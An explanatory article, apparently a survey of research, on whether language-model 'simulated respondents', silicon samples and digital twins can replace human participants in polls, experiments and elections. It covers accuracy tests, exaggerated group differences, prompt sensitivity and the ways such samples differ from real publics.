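# Can language models stand in for human participants? Simulated respondents tested against standpoint theory

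## What is a simulated respondent, and what would standing in for a person require?

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a human participant would. It may fill in a questionnaire, make a choice in an economics experiment, rate text or play the customer in a chatbot test. The idea took shape in academic papers in 2022 and has since become a business. The polling companies Gallup and YouGov are both developing simulated respondents. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, does not use them in its polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reported that when Pew's researchers tried them, they produced poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for some subgroups.

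Part of the disagreement over whether simulated respondents work comes from people wanting to use them for different things. Someone checking whether a survey question is confusing can tolerate a good deal of error, but a council deciding whether to build a road based on residents' opinions cannot.

### How a language model comes to answer as someone

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train the model on a very large collection of writing by having it predict each token from the ones before. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that reads "Can you come" and might assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas". After "Can you eat", "bananas" would be more likely than "home". To produce a longer text, the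 program randomly draws one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, a researcher can run one prompt a hundred times and get a spread of answers, though not necessarily the spread that a hundred people would give.

This first stage doesn't train the model to be any one speaker. To predict the next word well, it has to continue a sermon as a preacher would and a complaint as an angry customer would. Post-training then uses instructions and ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in the first stage and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a modern chatbot simulating a respondent is already playing the Assistant, so a character tuned to be helpful and well informed has to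 answer as someone who may be neither.

Researchers usually tell a language model whom to answer as with an instruction called a persona prompt. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a template that lists a person's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party, then tells the model to predict how this specific person would answer. It might describe a 52-year-old white woman from the Midwest with a bachelor's degree, conservative views and a Republican affiliation. The model is then given a question from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, such as how much confidence she has in the people running banks and financial institutions. It must reply with only the letter for "a great deal", "only some" or "hardly any". In a second version of the prompt, the model gives a probability for each option instead. Running the template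 with the profiles of a thousand real survey participants produces output in the form of a survey dataset, with one row per person.

The prompt contains seven facts about this woman. Everything else that shapes the answer comes from associations the model learned in training. If a bank refused her a loan last year, neither the prompt nor the training includes that fact.

### Who uses simulated respondents, and why

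A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents whose make-up mirrors that of a real population. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person. Sleegers distinguishes them by aim. A silicon sample tries to reproduce how a group's answers are distributed, while a digital twin tries to predict how a particular person would answer a new question. Digital twins also need more detailed prompts. Eckman (2025), a survey methodologist, orders prompts by detail, from no context to a persona to in-depth context, and twins are at the in-depth end.

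Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*). Gallup and its partner Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, then used the interviews and ordinary survey answers to build agents that predict responses to new questions. The industry also uses the word "twin" more loosely. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, apply it to agents that combine a census respondent's demographic details with political attitudes estimated by a statistical model. No one interviewed those respondents about their politics, so in the stricter sense the agents are a silicon sample rather than twins.

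AI developers use language models as stand-ins for people in two further ways. A rater proxy labels or scores text or model outputs in place of a human rater, for instance by judging whether a comment is abusive or which of two chatbot replies is better. A simulated user plays the human side of a conversation or task so that developers can test another AI system. It might play a traveller who wants to change a flight but has lost the booking number.

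The obvious attraction of simulated respondents is that they save money. According to Morris and colleagues, who work with the survey firm Verasight, only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Pollsters therefore have to contact many people for each completed interview. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Pew's surveys cost more than most because it picks home addresses at random and recruits by post. Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, paid $29 to have a model redo one of their surveys. Simulation also saves time. Chen and colleagues compare months of fieldwork with minutes of computing. They say the current users of simulated answers include product teams deciding which features to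 build, marketers trying out messages and policy analysts guessing at reactions. Political campaigns are also interested in focus groups of synthetic voters, which Karpas (2026) covers in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*.

Some uses of simulated respondents have less to do with saving money. People who label violent or abusive text for a living have to read it, and using a model as a rater proxy spares them that. Gallup hopes simulation might help model groups that pollsters find hard to reach, although a group that rarely answers surveys may also have left less evidence to base a simulation on.

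Gallup will not include simulated responses in its published population estimates or use them to replace direct measurement in its tracking research, and Marlar and Ritter call human and simulated results "not interchangeable". The company mostly intends to use simulation for preparation, such as pre-testing questions, refining hypotheses and trying out new concepts before paying for fieldwork. YouGov (2026) is more optimistic and advertises its digital twins as fundamentally better than the alternatives. Neither firm is disinterested, since both sell research. The same is true of Verasight, whose results have been discouraging and whose main product is surveys of real people.

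### Where the idea came from

Three papers that appeared between August 2022 and January 2023 framed the debate about simulated respondents. The most influential came from Argyle and colleagues, a group of political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, held many biases, each resembling the outlook of some part of the population, and that the right context would elicit the relevant one. Critics of language models at the time tended to treat bias as a single flaw running through a whole model. Argyle and colleagues named the property they described algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relations between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in various human groups.

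GPT-3 was a text predictor, not an assistant that could be given instructions, so the researchers wrote the start of a first-person statement for it to continue. One statement includes the line "Politically, I am a strong Republican", after a line on ideology and before lines on race, sex, income and age. Each statement used the details of one real participant in an existing survey. For the voting study, it ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker had voted for, and the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name.

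This procedure also dealt with a statistical problem. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model left to itself reproduces the wrong mixture of people. Write V for a vote and B for a background. The share of votes in a population is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds,

where P(V | B) is how people of a given background vote and P(B) is how common that background is. Silicon sampling takes the first term from the model and the second from a nationally representative survey. The correction fixes the mixture and nothing else. If the model is wrong about how people of some background vote, reweighting carries the mistake straight into the total.

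GPT-3's vote totals were fairly close to the survey's. It put Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1 percent, against 40.4 percent among participants in the American National Election Studies. Its estimate for Donald Trump was 4.5 points too low in 2016 and 6 points too high in 2020, an election held after its training data ended. In another study, the team had 2,873 people judge short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. These results were striking for 2022, but the voting test was easy because the backgrounds included party and ideology, which usually make an American's vote predictable. For "pure" independents, who lean to neither party, the correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.31 in 2012 and 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues also did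 not claim to simulate particular individuals, a caveat that the later digital twin industry has dropped.

Economists came to simulated respondents from theory, where they often deduce what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational agent, would do under given conditions. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed a second imaginary agent, *Homo silicus*, whose behaviour researchers find by running a language model. The current version of their paper includes an example based on a 1980s survey, in which 82 percent of people thought it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four price rises. Left-leaning personas objected more, and most personas objected more to steeper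 rises. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 runs gave the same answer, which would be unlikely among 100 real people.

They checked whether the model had merely memorised a famous study by translating the question, swapping the shovels for bread or sunscreen and having GPT-4 write versions meant to break the pattern. Even so, they treat the results as suggestions that need confirming with people, and see piloting as the most obvious use. In their view this sort of experiment is closer to economic theory than to data collection. (All three have a financial interest in the company that offers the software they used.)

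Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated behaviour rather than opinions. In their "Turing Experiments", a model writes the record of an experiment for a whole sample of participants, who differ only in surname and title. One experiment re-ran Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give another person what seem to be increasingly strong electric shocks. In one record, the shocks have reached 315 volts and the victim is pounding on the wall. A Ms. Wagner asks what she should do, learns that silence counts as a wrong answer, and presses the stop button. No one had to experience the distress that the original study caused. The larger models reproduced the known findings in three of the four experiments, and how they failed the fourth matters for what standing in means.

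### Five things "standing in" can mean

In the least demanding sense, standing in for people means matching a population total. If 18 percent of adults have a great deal of confidence in banks, the figure in the silicon sample should be about 18 percent.

A stricter sense also requires the right differences between groups and the right relations between answers. Suppose that conservatives and liberals are equally numerous and that 18 percent of each have a great deal of confidence in banks. A simulation that puts the figure at 36 percent for conservatives and zero for liberals gets the total right but invents a political divide. Chen and colleagues found a real case of this kind of error. Political views accounted for about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. The same models came close to the overall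 spread of answers across the survey when prompted for probabilities. They might have given a bank a usable national figure, but they would have misled its marketing department about which customers to win over.

A third task is predicting an individual's answers. Demographics limit how accurate any such prediction can be, because people with identical profiles disagree. The fair comparison is with a table listing the most common answer among people with each profile, and none of Chen and colleagues' four models beat it.

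A method that predicts individuals well can still fail in other ways. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compared four language models with conventional statistical learning methods, using European survey data on attitudes to AI. The statistical methods predicted individuals better than any of the language models, but their predictions varied much less than people's real answers. The safest guess about someone you know little about lies near the average, so a thousand such guesses produce a population with hardly any extremes. The paper concludes that a simulation needs testing on whichever property its intended use depends on.

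The fourth sense concerns what an answer is evidence of. Survey researchers call the thing a question is meant to measure, such as trust or anxiety, a construct. Aher and colleagues' fourth experiment shows how a simulation can fail to measure it. They asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. People answer such questions by guessing, and researchers study how the guesses scatter around the truth. With the newer GPT models, most simulated participants gave the correct figure of 660 degrees, which was a stored fact rather than an estimate. Older models did not do this, and Aher and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that makes assistants truthful. The failure is easy to see here because the answers are too accurate to pass for people's guesses. It would be much harder to spot in a model that gave the right figure for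 presidential approval because its training text was full of published polls.

Last, standing in for someone can mean speaking for them. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew, argues in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that polls give the public a voice in politics and business. Kennedy accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of polling is to ask them. A person who takes a survey can refuse a question, object to its wording, or have changed their mind since last year, and the answer is theirs in a way that a correct prediction of it is not. This is partly a claim about democracy, and measuring a model's errors cannot refute it. Standing in for a person under standpoint theory, a feminist account of how social position bears on knowledge, would require much more.

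### Measurement or forecast?

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks pollsters whether polls are measurements or forecasts, a question that helps to separate these senses. A forecast is about a quantity that does not exist yet, such as the number of votes a candidate will receive. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists now and can be quantified, and "the share of likely voters who would choose this candidate today" is much vaguer than a count of ballots.

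A forecast is judged by whether it turns out right, so it doesn't have to come from talking to voters. Economic growth and the president's approval rating may be enough, and so may a language model. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races in November 2026, synthetic survey data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. One can dispute the choice of races, but everyone agrees on the actual margins.

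Most survey questions have no such check. If a silicon sample and a human panel disagree about trust in banks, no count can show which is right, and Recht reasonably asks why we should defer to the online panel. Human polls also rely on models. Pollsters adjust their raw figures to account for people who did not respond, and with response rates near 1 percent, the adjustments greatly affect the results. A defender of simulation can fairly say that it differs from a modern poll in degree, but the difference is large. Even a heavily adjusted human poll includes new answers that can contradict the predictions of the pollster's model. A silicon sample has no equivalent input unless someone collects it.

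Morris and colleagues accordingly call synthetic samples "predictions, not measurements". Such predictions could be useful as forecasts of what a survey would find, but the only way to check them is to run the survey, which is the expense that the simulation was supposed to save. Anyone who relies on simulated answers is therefore extrapolating from questions that people have answered to questions that they have not. Morris and colleagues' own system came within about two points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters have asked about thousands of times, but was off by nearly 13 points on how much people had heard about recent events in Venezuela.

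## How closely do simulated samples match real surveys and experiments?

Simulated respondents do best at predicting the results of experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers show different material to randomly chosen groups, such as two versions of an argument for a carbon tax, and then ask everyone the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026) tested whether a model could predict such effects. Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, led the work, according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Her team built an archive of 70 preregistered American experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

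The team had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans who had seen each version of the material, then subtracted one average from the other to predict each effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. Memory does not explain the result, because correlations stayed high for studies that no one had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended.

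A correlation of 0.85 means that the model is good at telling large effects from small ones. It does not measure whether the predicted sizes are right, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the sizes. The number of participants a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a researcher who plans for a predicted effect of 6 points when the true effect is 3 will recruit about a quarter of the people required. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many interventions side by side. Pooled expert forecasters did no better there.

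Treatment effects may be easier to simulate than opinions. If a model makes every simulated respondent 10 points too favourable to a carbon tax, whichever argument they read, subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the error. A survey has no second group to subtract, so the error remains. Success with experiments is therefore weak evidence that a simulated sample can accurately estimate support for a tax.

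Further training seems to help models predict how people respond in experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 studies and trained models on them. Predictions improved even for studies completely absent from the training set.

### What the good survey scores measure

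Survey results are also encouraging. Maier and colleagues (2025), from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 real respondents in 57 surveys about personal care products. The model wrote a sentence about how likely each shopper was to buy the product, rather than giving a rating from 1 to 5. Software then converted the sentence into a spread of ratings by comparing it with reference statements. The simulated shoppers reached about 90 percent of human test-retest reliability, meaning they ranked the products by appeal almost as well as a second human survey would have. A company choosing which of ten toothpaste ideas to develop mostly needs that ranking, but it would need other evidence to forecast sales or learn which customers like the winner.

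González-Bustamante and colleagues (2025) tested simulated answers against a Chilean opinion survey and reported F1 scores above 0.90 on questions about trust. F1 combines precision, the share of people labelled "distrusts" who do distrust, with recall, the share of those who distrust whom the model labels that way. A high F1 is much less impressive when most people give the same answer than when opinion is divided. If 90 percent of people distrust political parties, a program that answers "distrust" for everyone has a precision of 0.90, perfect recall and an F1 of about 0.95 for that answer, even though it uses no information about individual respondents.

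Chen and colleagues compared the overall spread of model and human answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. On their ten American questions, models that gave a probability for each option scored between 0.011 and 0.023, very close to the human distribution. The same models scored between 0.056 and 0.090 when they had to pick one answer. The differences were much larger on questions about values in 63 countries, where the three models that produced usable probabilities scored about 0.04 and single answers scored between 0.23 and 0.38.

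Single answers do worse because they don't show how divided a group is. If a model has correctly learned that 55 percent of people with some profile support a policy, and is asked for the likeliest answer, it outputs "support" for each of them, making the simulated group unanimous. It is therefore better to ask for probabilities when building a silicon sample, although this doesn't remove the problem described next.

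### How a correct total can hide a wrong public

Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other support a policy. A simulation puts these figures at 90 and 10 percent. If each supporter counts as 1 and each opponent as 0, the variance within a group with support *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance between the groups is the average squared difference between each group's support and the overall support.

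| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the first group | 55% | 90% |
| Support in the second group | 45% | 10% |
| Support overall | 50% | 50% |
| Variance between groups | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Variance within groups | 0.2475 | 0.09 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The simulation matches the real data exactly in both the total and the total variance. But group membership accounts for 1 percent of the variation among real people (0.0025 / 0.25) and 64 percent in the simulation. Someone reading the simulated data would conclude that the policy splits the country. They would also miss most of the dissenters in the first group, because 45 percent of its real members oppose the policy but only 10 percent of its simulated members do.

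The numbers are invented, but the pattern is close to what several studies have found. In Chen and colleagues' American data, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but between 60 and 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. The researchers also considered a marketing team that wants to know which segment of the public is keenest on something. The simulated respondents exaggerated the gaps between segments two to four times and pointed to the wrong segment in 50 to 72 percent of cases. On the cross-cultural questions, they showed large divides where real people barely differed in up to 41 percent of cases. Asking for probabilities did not reliably reduce any of these errors, and the more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

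Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, show how errors about groups can cancel out. They tested about 30 models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey with over 17,000 participants. On the median question, the best models misestimated overall support by about 6.5 points and the worst by about 23. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error was 9 points for the whole sample, 11 for Democrats, 11 for independents and 29 for Republicans. The error was smaller for the whole sample than for any party group because the model overestimated some groups' support for a policy and underestimated others'. The models relied on party more than on any other trait, and far more than people's actual answers warranted.

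It might seem that rare groups are the main difficulty, and Shor and colleagues single out Black Republicans as a group that models handle badly. Their own figures suggest that the trouble starts with being Republican. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white ones. It did, however, put the majority on the right side for white Republicans on 83 percent of the issues, compared with only half for Black Republicans, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. (The survey had only 121 Black Republicans, so the human figures for them are rough too.)

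Pew's September 2026 test of digital twins covers newer systems and reaches a similar conclusion. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports especially large errors for groups including Republicans and Black adults. The synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to present some answers as nearly universal. Pew's randomly recruited panel gives it some of the best human data for comparison. Pew also has less to gain from the result than a start-up selling simulations, though its reputation rests on interviewing people.

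Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration from a 2020 election survey. A model's accuracy at one level of demographic aggregation did not hold at others, and the models underrepresented minority opinions. So a buyer who sees that a silicon sample matches the figures for women and for Black adults cannot assume that it also matches those for Black women.

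Some studies do not find exaggerated differences between groups. In the 2026 Senate test by Verasight, simulated voters got the direction of most demographic divides right but made them too small. A Lithuanian study of employees found that switching a profile from non-manager to manager changed the models' answers by about as much as real managers and non-managers differ. The size of the real difference may matter. American votes split so sharply by race, age and education that there is limited room to overstate the divide, whereas confidence in banks hardly varies with politics, which leaves much more room. The Lithuanian results only partly fit this explanation, because men and women in that study gave similar answers and the models still added almost no difference between them. Researchers who want to correct for the distortion therefore cannot assume that models always exaggerate group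 differences.

### Do the answers hang together as people's do?

Much social science studies how answers relate to each other, such as whether people who distrust the courts also distrust doctors. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) tested whether 28 models reproduce these relations, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. Their main measure was constraint, which is how strongly a person's opinions are linked.

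One measure of constraint is the share of variation in answers accounted for by the first principal component, the single weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation. That share would be about 2 percent (1/52) if the 52 opinions were unrelated, and nearly all of the variation if everyone's opinions followed from their place on a line from left to right. People fall somewhere in between, and the simulated respondents were substantially more constrained than people, whichever model produced them.

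Barrie and Cerina also found that holding demographic traits constant weakened the links between opinions far more in the simulations than among real people. Most of the models' consistency seems to have come from the persona prompt. Real people's opinions are also connected for reasons that demographics don't capture, such as what their parents believed or a bad year at work. The models overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and missed the secondary ones. In practice, simulated samples would include too few people whose views don't fit the main dimension, such as a churchgoing trade unionist who wants higher taxes and stricter abortion laws.

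The Lithuanian study mentioned above, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), is the most thorough test of this kind. It used 263 employees' answers to 68 questions about their work, their engagement with it and their attitudes to change. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education, role and sector, and had the models fill in the whole questionnaire. The Lithuanian data made the test harder because the models were trained on much less text in Lithuanian than in English.

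A similarity score from 0 to 1 combines the spread of answers, the correlations between questions, the reliability of the scales, the size of a known indirect effect and the differences between groups. The best language model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, which is what a perfect simulation of them would score. This is below 1 because 100 people never exactly resemble the full sample of 263. A Gaussian copula, fitted only to the other 163 employees, scored 0.82. This is a statistical method that generates artificial respondents by reproducing how often people choose each answer and which answers go together.

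Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė take this as evidence against the models, since a method with no language model did as well as the best of them. A more generous reading is that matching the copula is quite an achievement if the aim is to get a first impression before anyone has answered. The copula needed 163 people to answer the same questions it was simulating, whereas the model needed none. The comparison also depends on the weights, and the best model is clearly ahead of that copula when the indirect effect and group differences are given more weight.

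Other results in the study are less favorable. A simple classifier could tell simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly for every model, including the highest-scoring ones, but could not do so for artificial respondents generated by a copula fitted to the full sample. The models also used too narrow a range of the scale. The typical standard deviation of one simulated person's answers across the questionnaire was 0.79, against 1.19 for a real person. A statistical model trained on the simulated employees predicted real ones less accurately than guessing the average.

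These faults could mislead a researcher about indirect effects. Among the real employees, a positive attitude to change went with more engagement at work, which went with better self-rated performance. This indirect effect was 0.16 in the human data but between 0.69 and 1.19 in the data from five of the models. The simulated data also contained statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data had none. A student who ran the study on simulated employees could have reported four effects in Lithuanian workplaces that the data from real employees don't support.

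### The 2026 elections

Election results give simulations a firm check, but voting is also a favourable subject for them, because newspapers and pollsters write about it constantly.

Many earlier tests used elections that might have been covered in the models' training data. Verasight avoided this in its Senate test by fixing its forecasts five weeks before election day. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a statistical table of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 results and current party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The forecasts picked 9 of the 14 winners, compared with 10 for polling averages from the same day as the forecasts.

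Much of the polls' clearer advantage on the margin between the parties (an error of 6.4 points against the simulation's 8.3) comes from the simulation's larger Republican lean, which averaged 5.7 points against 3.8 for the polls. With each method's average lean removed, the error is about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls, so the two were not far apart at judging which states were better or worse for a party. Forecasters cannot make this correction until the votes are counted. The simulation did worst with young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. These voters' choices don't follow from their party, and campaigns spend a lot of money trying to find out what they think.

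Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in this result, and fourteen races is a small sample. However, the company published its method and used a state-of-the-art model, and the forecasts had a fixed date.

In the same election season, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) found an error in the opposite direction when they simulated voters for the House of Representatives in *Polling Without People*. They gave their personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read, and then took them through the steps people are thought to follow when answering a survey question. This produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. A version based on demographics alone had underestimated the lead relative to that average, and the added detail overshot it by 10 points. Jonaitis and colleagues call leftward bias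 a persistent challenge, but Verasight's simulated voters leaned right. The direction of the bias seems to depend on how a team builds its simulation, which makes it hard to fix with a standard correction.

### Wording, order and "don't know"

Pollsters have long known that changing the wording of a question changes the answers. With simulated respondents, the prompt also describes the person, so the answers can change with the wording of that description, such as whether it mentions age or state first. This has no equivalent in real respondents, who stay the same however they are described.

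Shor and colleagues tested the effect of line order by shuffling the lines of the same 200 people's profiles 100 times, without changing a word, and giving them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Depending on the order, support for cutting police spending ranged from 36 to 52 percent, enough to turn a minority into a majority. Across the 30 policies, the gap between the highest and lowest results was 6 to 20 points. These are the extremes of 100 runs, and typical deviations were only 1 to 4 points. Some of the variation may also be the model's ordinary randomness, and the model is now old. But a researcher who runs one prompt once can't tell whether the result is near the middle of the range or at one end.

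Newer models' answers also depend on how the prompt is presented. In the Lithuanian study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same simulated employees the questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English. Average answers shifted by 0.26 points on the rating scale, about five times as much as when the researchers repeated a run. They also tried writing the profile as a paragraph instead of a list, leaving out two details about change at the person's workplace. This changed the ranking of the models considerably, so the best model for one prompt may not be the best for another.

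In one of the first critical studies, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that the same prompt to ChatGPT gave different results over three months, as Verasight recounts. They also found that ChatGPT's answers varied far less than those of real survey participants. According to Shor and colleagues, ChatGPT reproduced the overall figures in that study but not the links between people's characteristics and their opinions, and later papers have mostly cited the study for the match in overall figures.

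Developers have since made simulations more repeatable, but this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that tested repeatability and accuracy separately. The researchers ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They recruited people for comparison and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, giving 11,648 observations on 123 variables in all. The average consistency score between waves was 0.59 when a single prompt generated a whole batch of respondents, and 0.75 when respondents were generated one after another. It rose to 0.86 when the researchers first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, practically the same as the 0.87 for people.

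Agreement with the human answers remained below 0.50 under nearly all of these conditions. The better procedures mainly made repeated simulated samples more consistent with one another. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable across waves. Perceptions of the products and relations between variables, which are presumably what a maker of plant-based burgers would pay to learn about, were less stable.

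Adding more simulated respondents doesn't help much either. In a survey of people, increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 reduces the margin of sampling error from roughly 4.4 points to 1.4. When Morris and colleagues made the same increase with simulated respondents, their average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. Nearly all of the error came from the model, and drawing more answers from the same model reproduces its mistakes more precisely. The usual margin of error for 5,000 answers would therefore be badly misleading if the answers were simulated.

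Simulated respondents also rarely answer "don't know." FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports that in Verasight's first test, which compared 1,500 people with 1,500 matched simulations, about 3 percent of people gave that answer to questions about politics, while even the best model almost never did. This difference matters little for presidential approval, but much more on subjects few people have thought about, where a survey's main finding may be that the public has no view. A charity that used simulated respondents to study an obscure regulation, for example, could end up reporting opinions that the public does not hold.

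### When is a match likely?

The most useful guide to where simulation works is *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), because pollsters and market researchers were invited to submit any questions they liked. The subjects ranged from the state of democracy to whether the respondent could beat a velociraptor in a fight. Verasight put the questions to 2,000 American adults and to GPT-5.2, which was given a persona for each adult.

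On the 52 questions that allowed one answer, the simulated share of people choosing each option was off by 14.5 percentage points on average, but the error varied widely by question. It was 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American, and below 4 on interest in visiting a hypothetical theme park called "Trump Land", which pollsters have probably never asked about. The error was 30 points on experiences of inadequate medical care and 33 on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. By category, the average error was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4.

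Morris and Leff identify two conditions for success. The model must have learned how different groups feel about the subject, and the groups must differ in ways that the persona prompt describes. Attitudes to Trump Land meet both conditions, since the personas included each person's vote in 2024. Answers about whether a doctor has ever failed to treat someone properly depend on that person's experiences, which vary widely among people of the same age, race and party.

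Morris and Leff left questions that allow several answers out of the average because GPT-5.2 did so badly on them. The model tended to tick one or two obvious options. People chose from 77 options in these questions, and the model never selected 24 of them, including one that 40 percent of the human participants had ticked.

A model may also be able to answer newly worded questions by using what it already knows about the topic. *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* (冯, 2026) describes a study in *iScience* in which Israeli researchers reported asking ChatGPT to write personality questionnaires from a psychiatric manual and, for comparison, from an astrology textbook. ChatGPT predicted the average answers of 600 people to these items, and the correlations between them, before anyone had filled them in. The items were new, but they covered familiar traits, such as often doubting other people's motives. The unpublished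 experiments in the *Nature* paper may also have covered familiar topics, since researchers have been testing ways to persuade people for decades.

Simulated answers are less accurate when the subject is new or little discussed. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes errors of about 4 points on Trump's approval rating, and much worse predictions on subjects that are less heavily polled and polarised. A third report found that simulated answers about brand awareness and product testing were much worse than those about politics. These findings are compatible with the Colgate results, despite the apparent conflict, because the two measured different things. Simulated respondents can rank toothpastes correctly by average appeal even if every percentage is wrong.

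Newer models may not simulate people more accurately. When OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5, Verasight reran its first test and found that both did worse than the smaller and older GPT-4o mini. Morris and colleagues tried adding newer models, combinations of models and live news to their own system, and some of these changes made its answers worse. All of these tests used prompting. Kolluri and colleagues' results suggest that training models on people's actual answers is more promising, at least for simulating experiments. Developers are also trying to improve simulations by using detailed information about particular individuals.

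For now, a prompted model will probably come within a few points of the national total on a one-answer question about a much-discussed and polarised subject, if the user supplies each persona's politics. It can also be a reasonable guide to which of several messages will persuade more people or which product will appeal most. It is likely to be wrong, possibly by 20 or 30 points, about personal experiences, recent events, small groups and how one opinion relates to another. Morris and Leff advise judging beforehand how well demographics are likely to predict the answers. By that standard, a language model would be unsuitable for a hospital that wants to know how often patients feel their care was inadequate, but might be useful to a theme park developer with a very specific idea.

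## Does more data about people make the simulation accurate?

Most of the silicon samples described so far gave the model only a few facts about each person. Defenders of simulation reply that a model given more than age, race and party will rely less on group averages. This might correct errors such as the exaggerated group differences that Smith reported from Pew's test. Developers can put more information about a person into the prompt, which makes a digital twin, or train the model further on many people's answers.

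### How to build a digital twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulated twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study. It asked for the person's life story, then about work, health, money, religion and politics. It could also ask follow-up questions, so if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about favourite trails. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments.

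To make a twin, the researchers put a participant's interview transcript into a prompt and told a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) to imitate that person. They then asked it a survey question without showing it the person's answer. The model itself is unchanged, so this kind of twin is an ordinary chatbot given a very long description. The researchers also built twins from survey answers alone and from interviews and surveys together. For comparison, they made simulated respondents from demographics or from a short paragraph each participant wrote.

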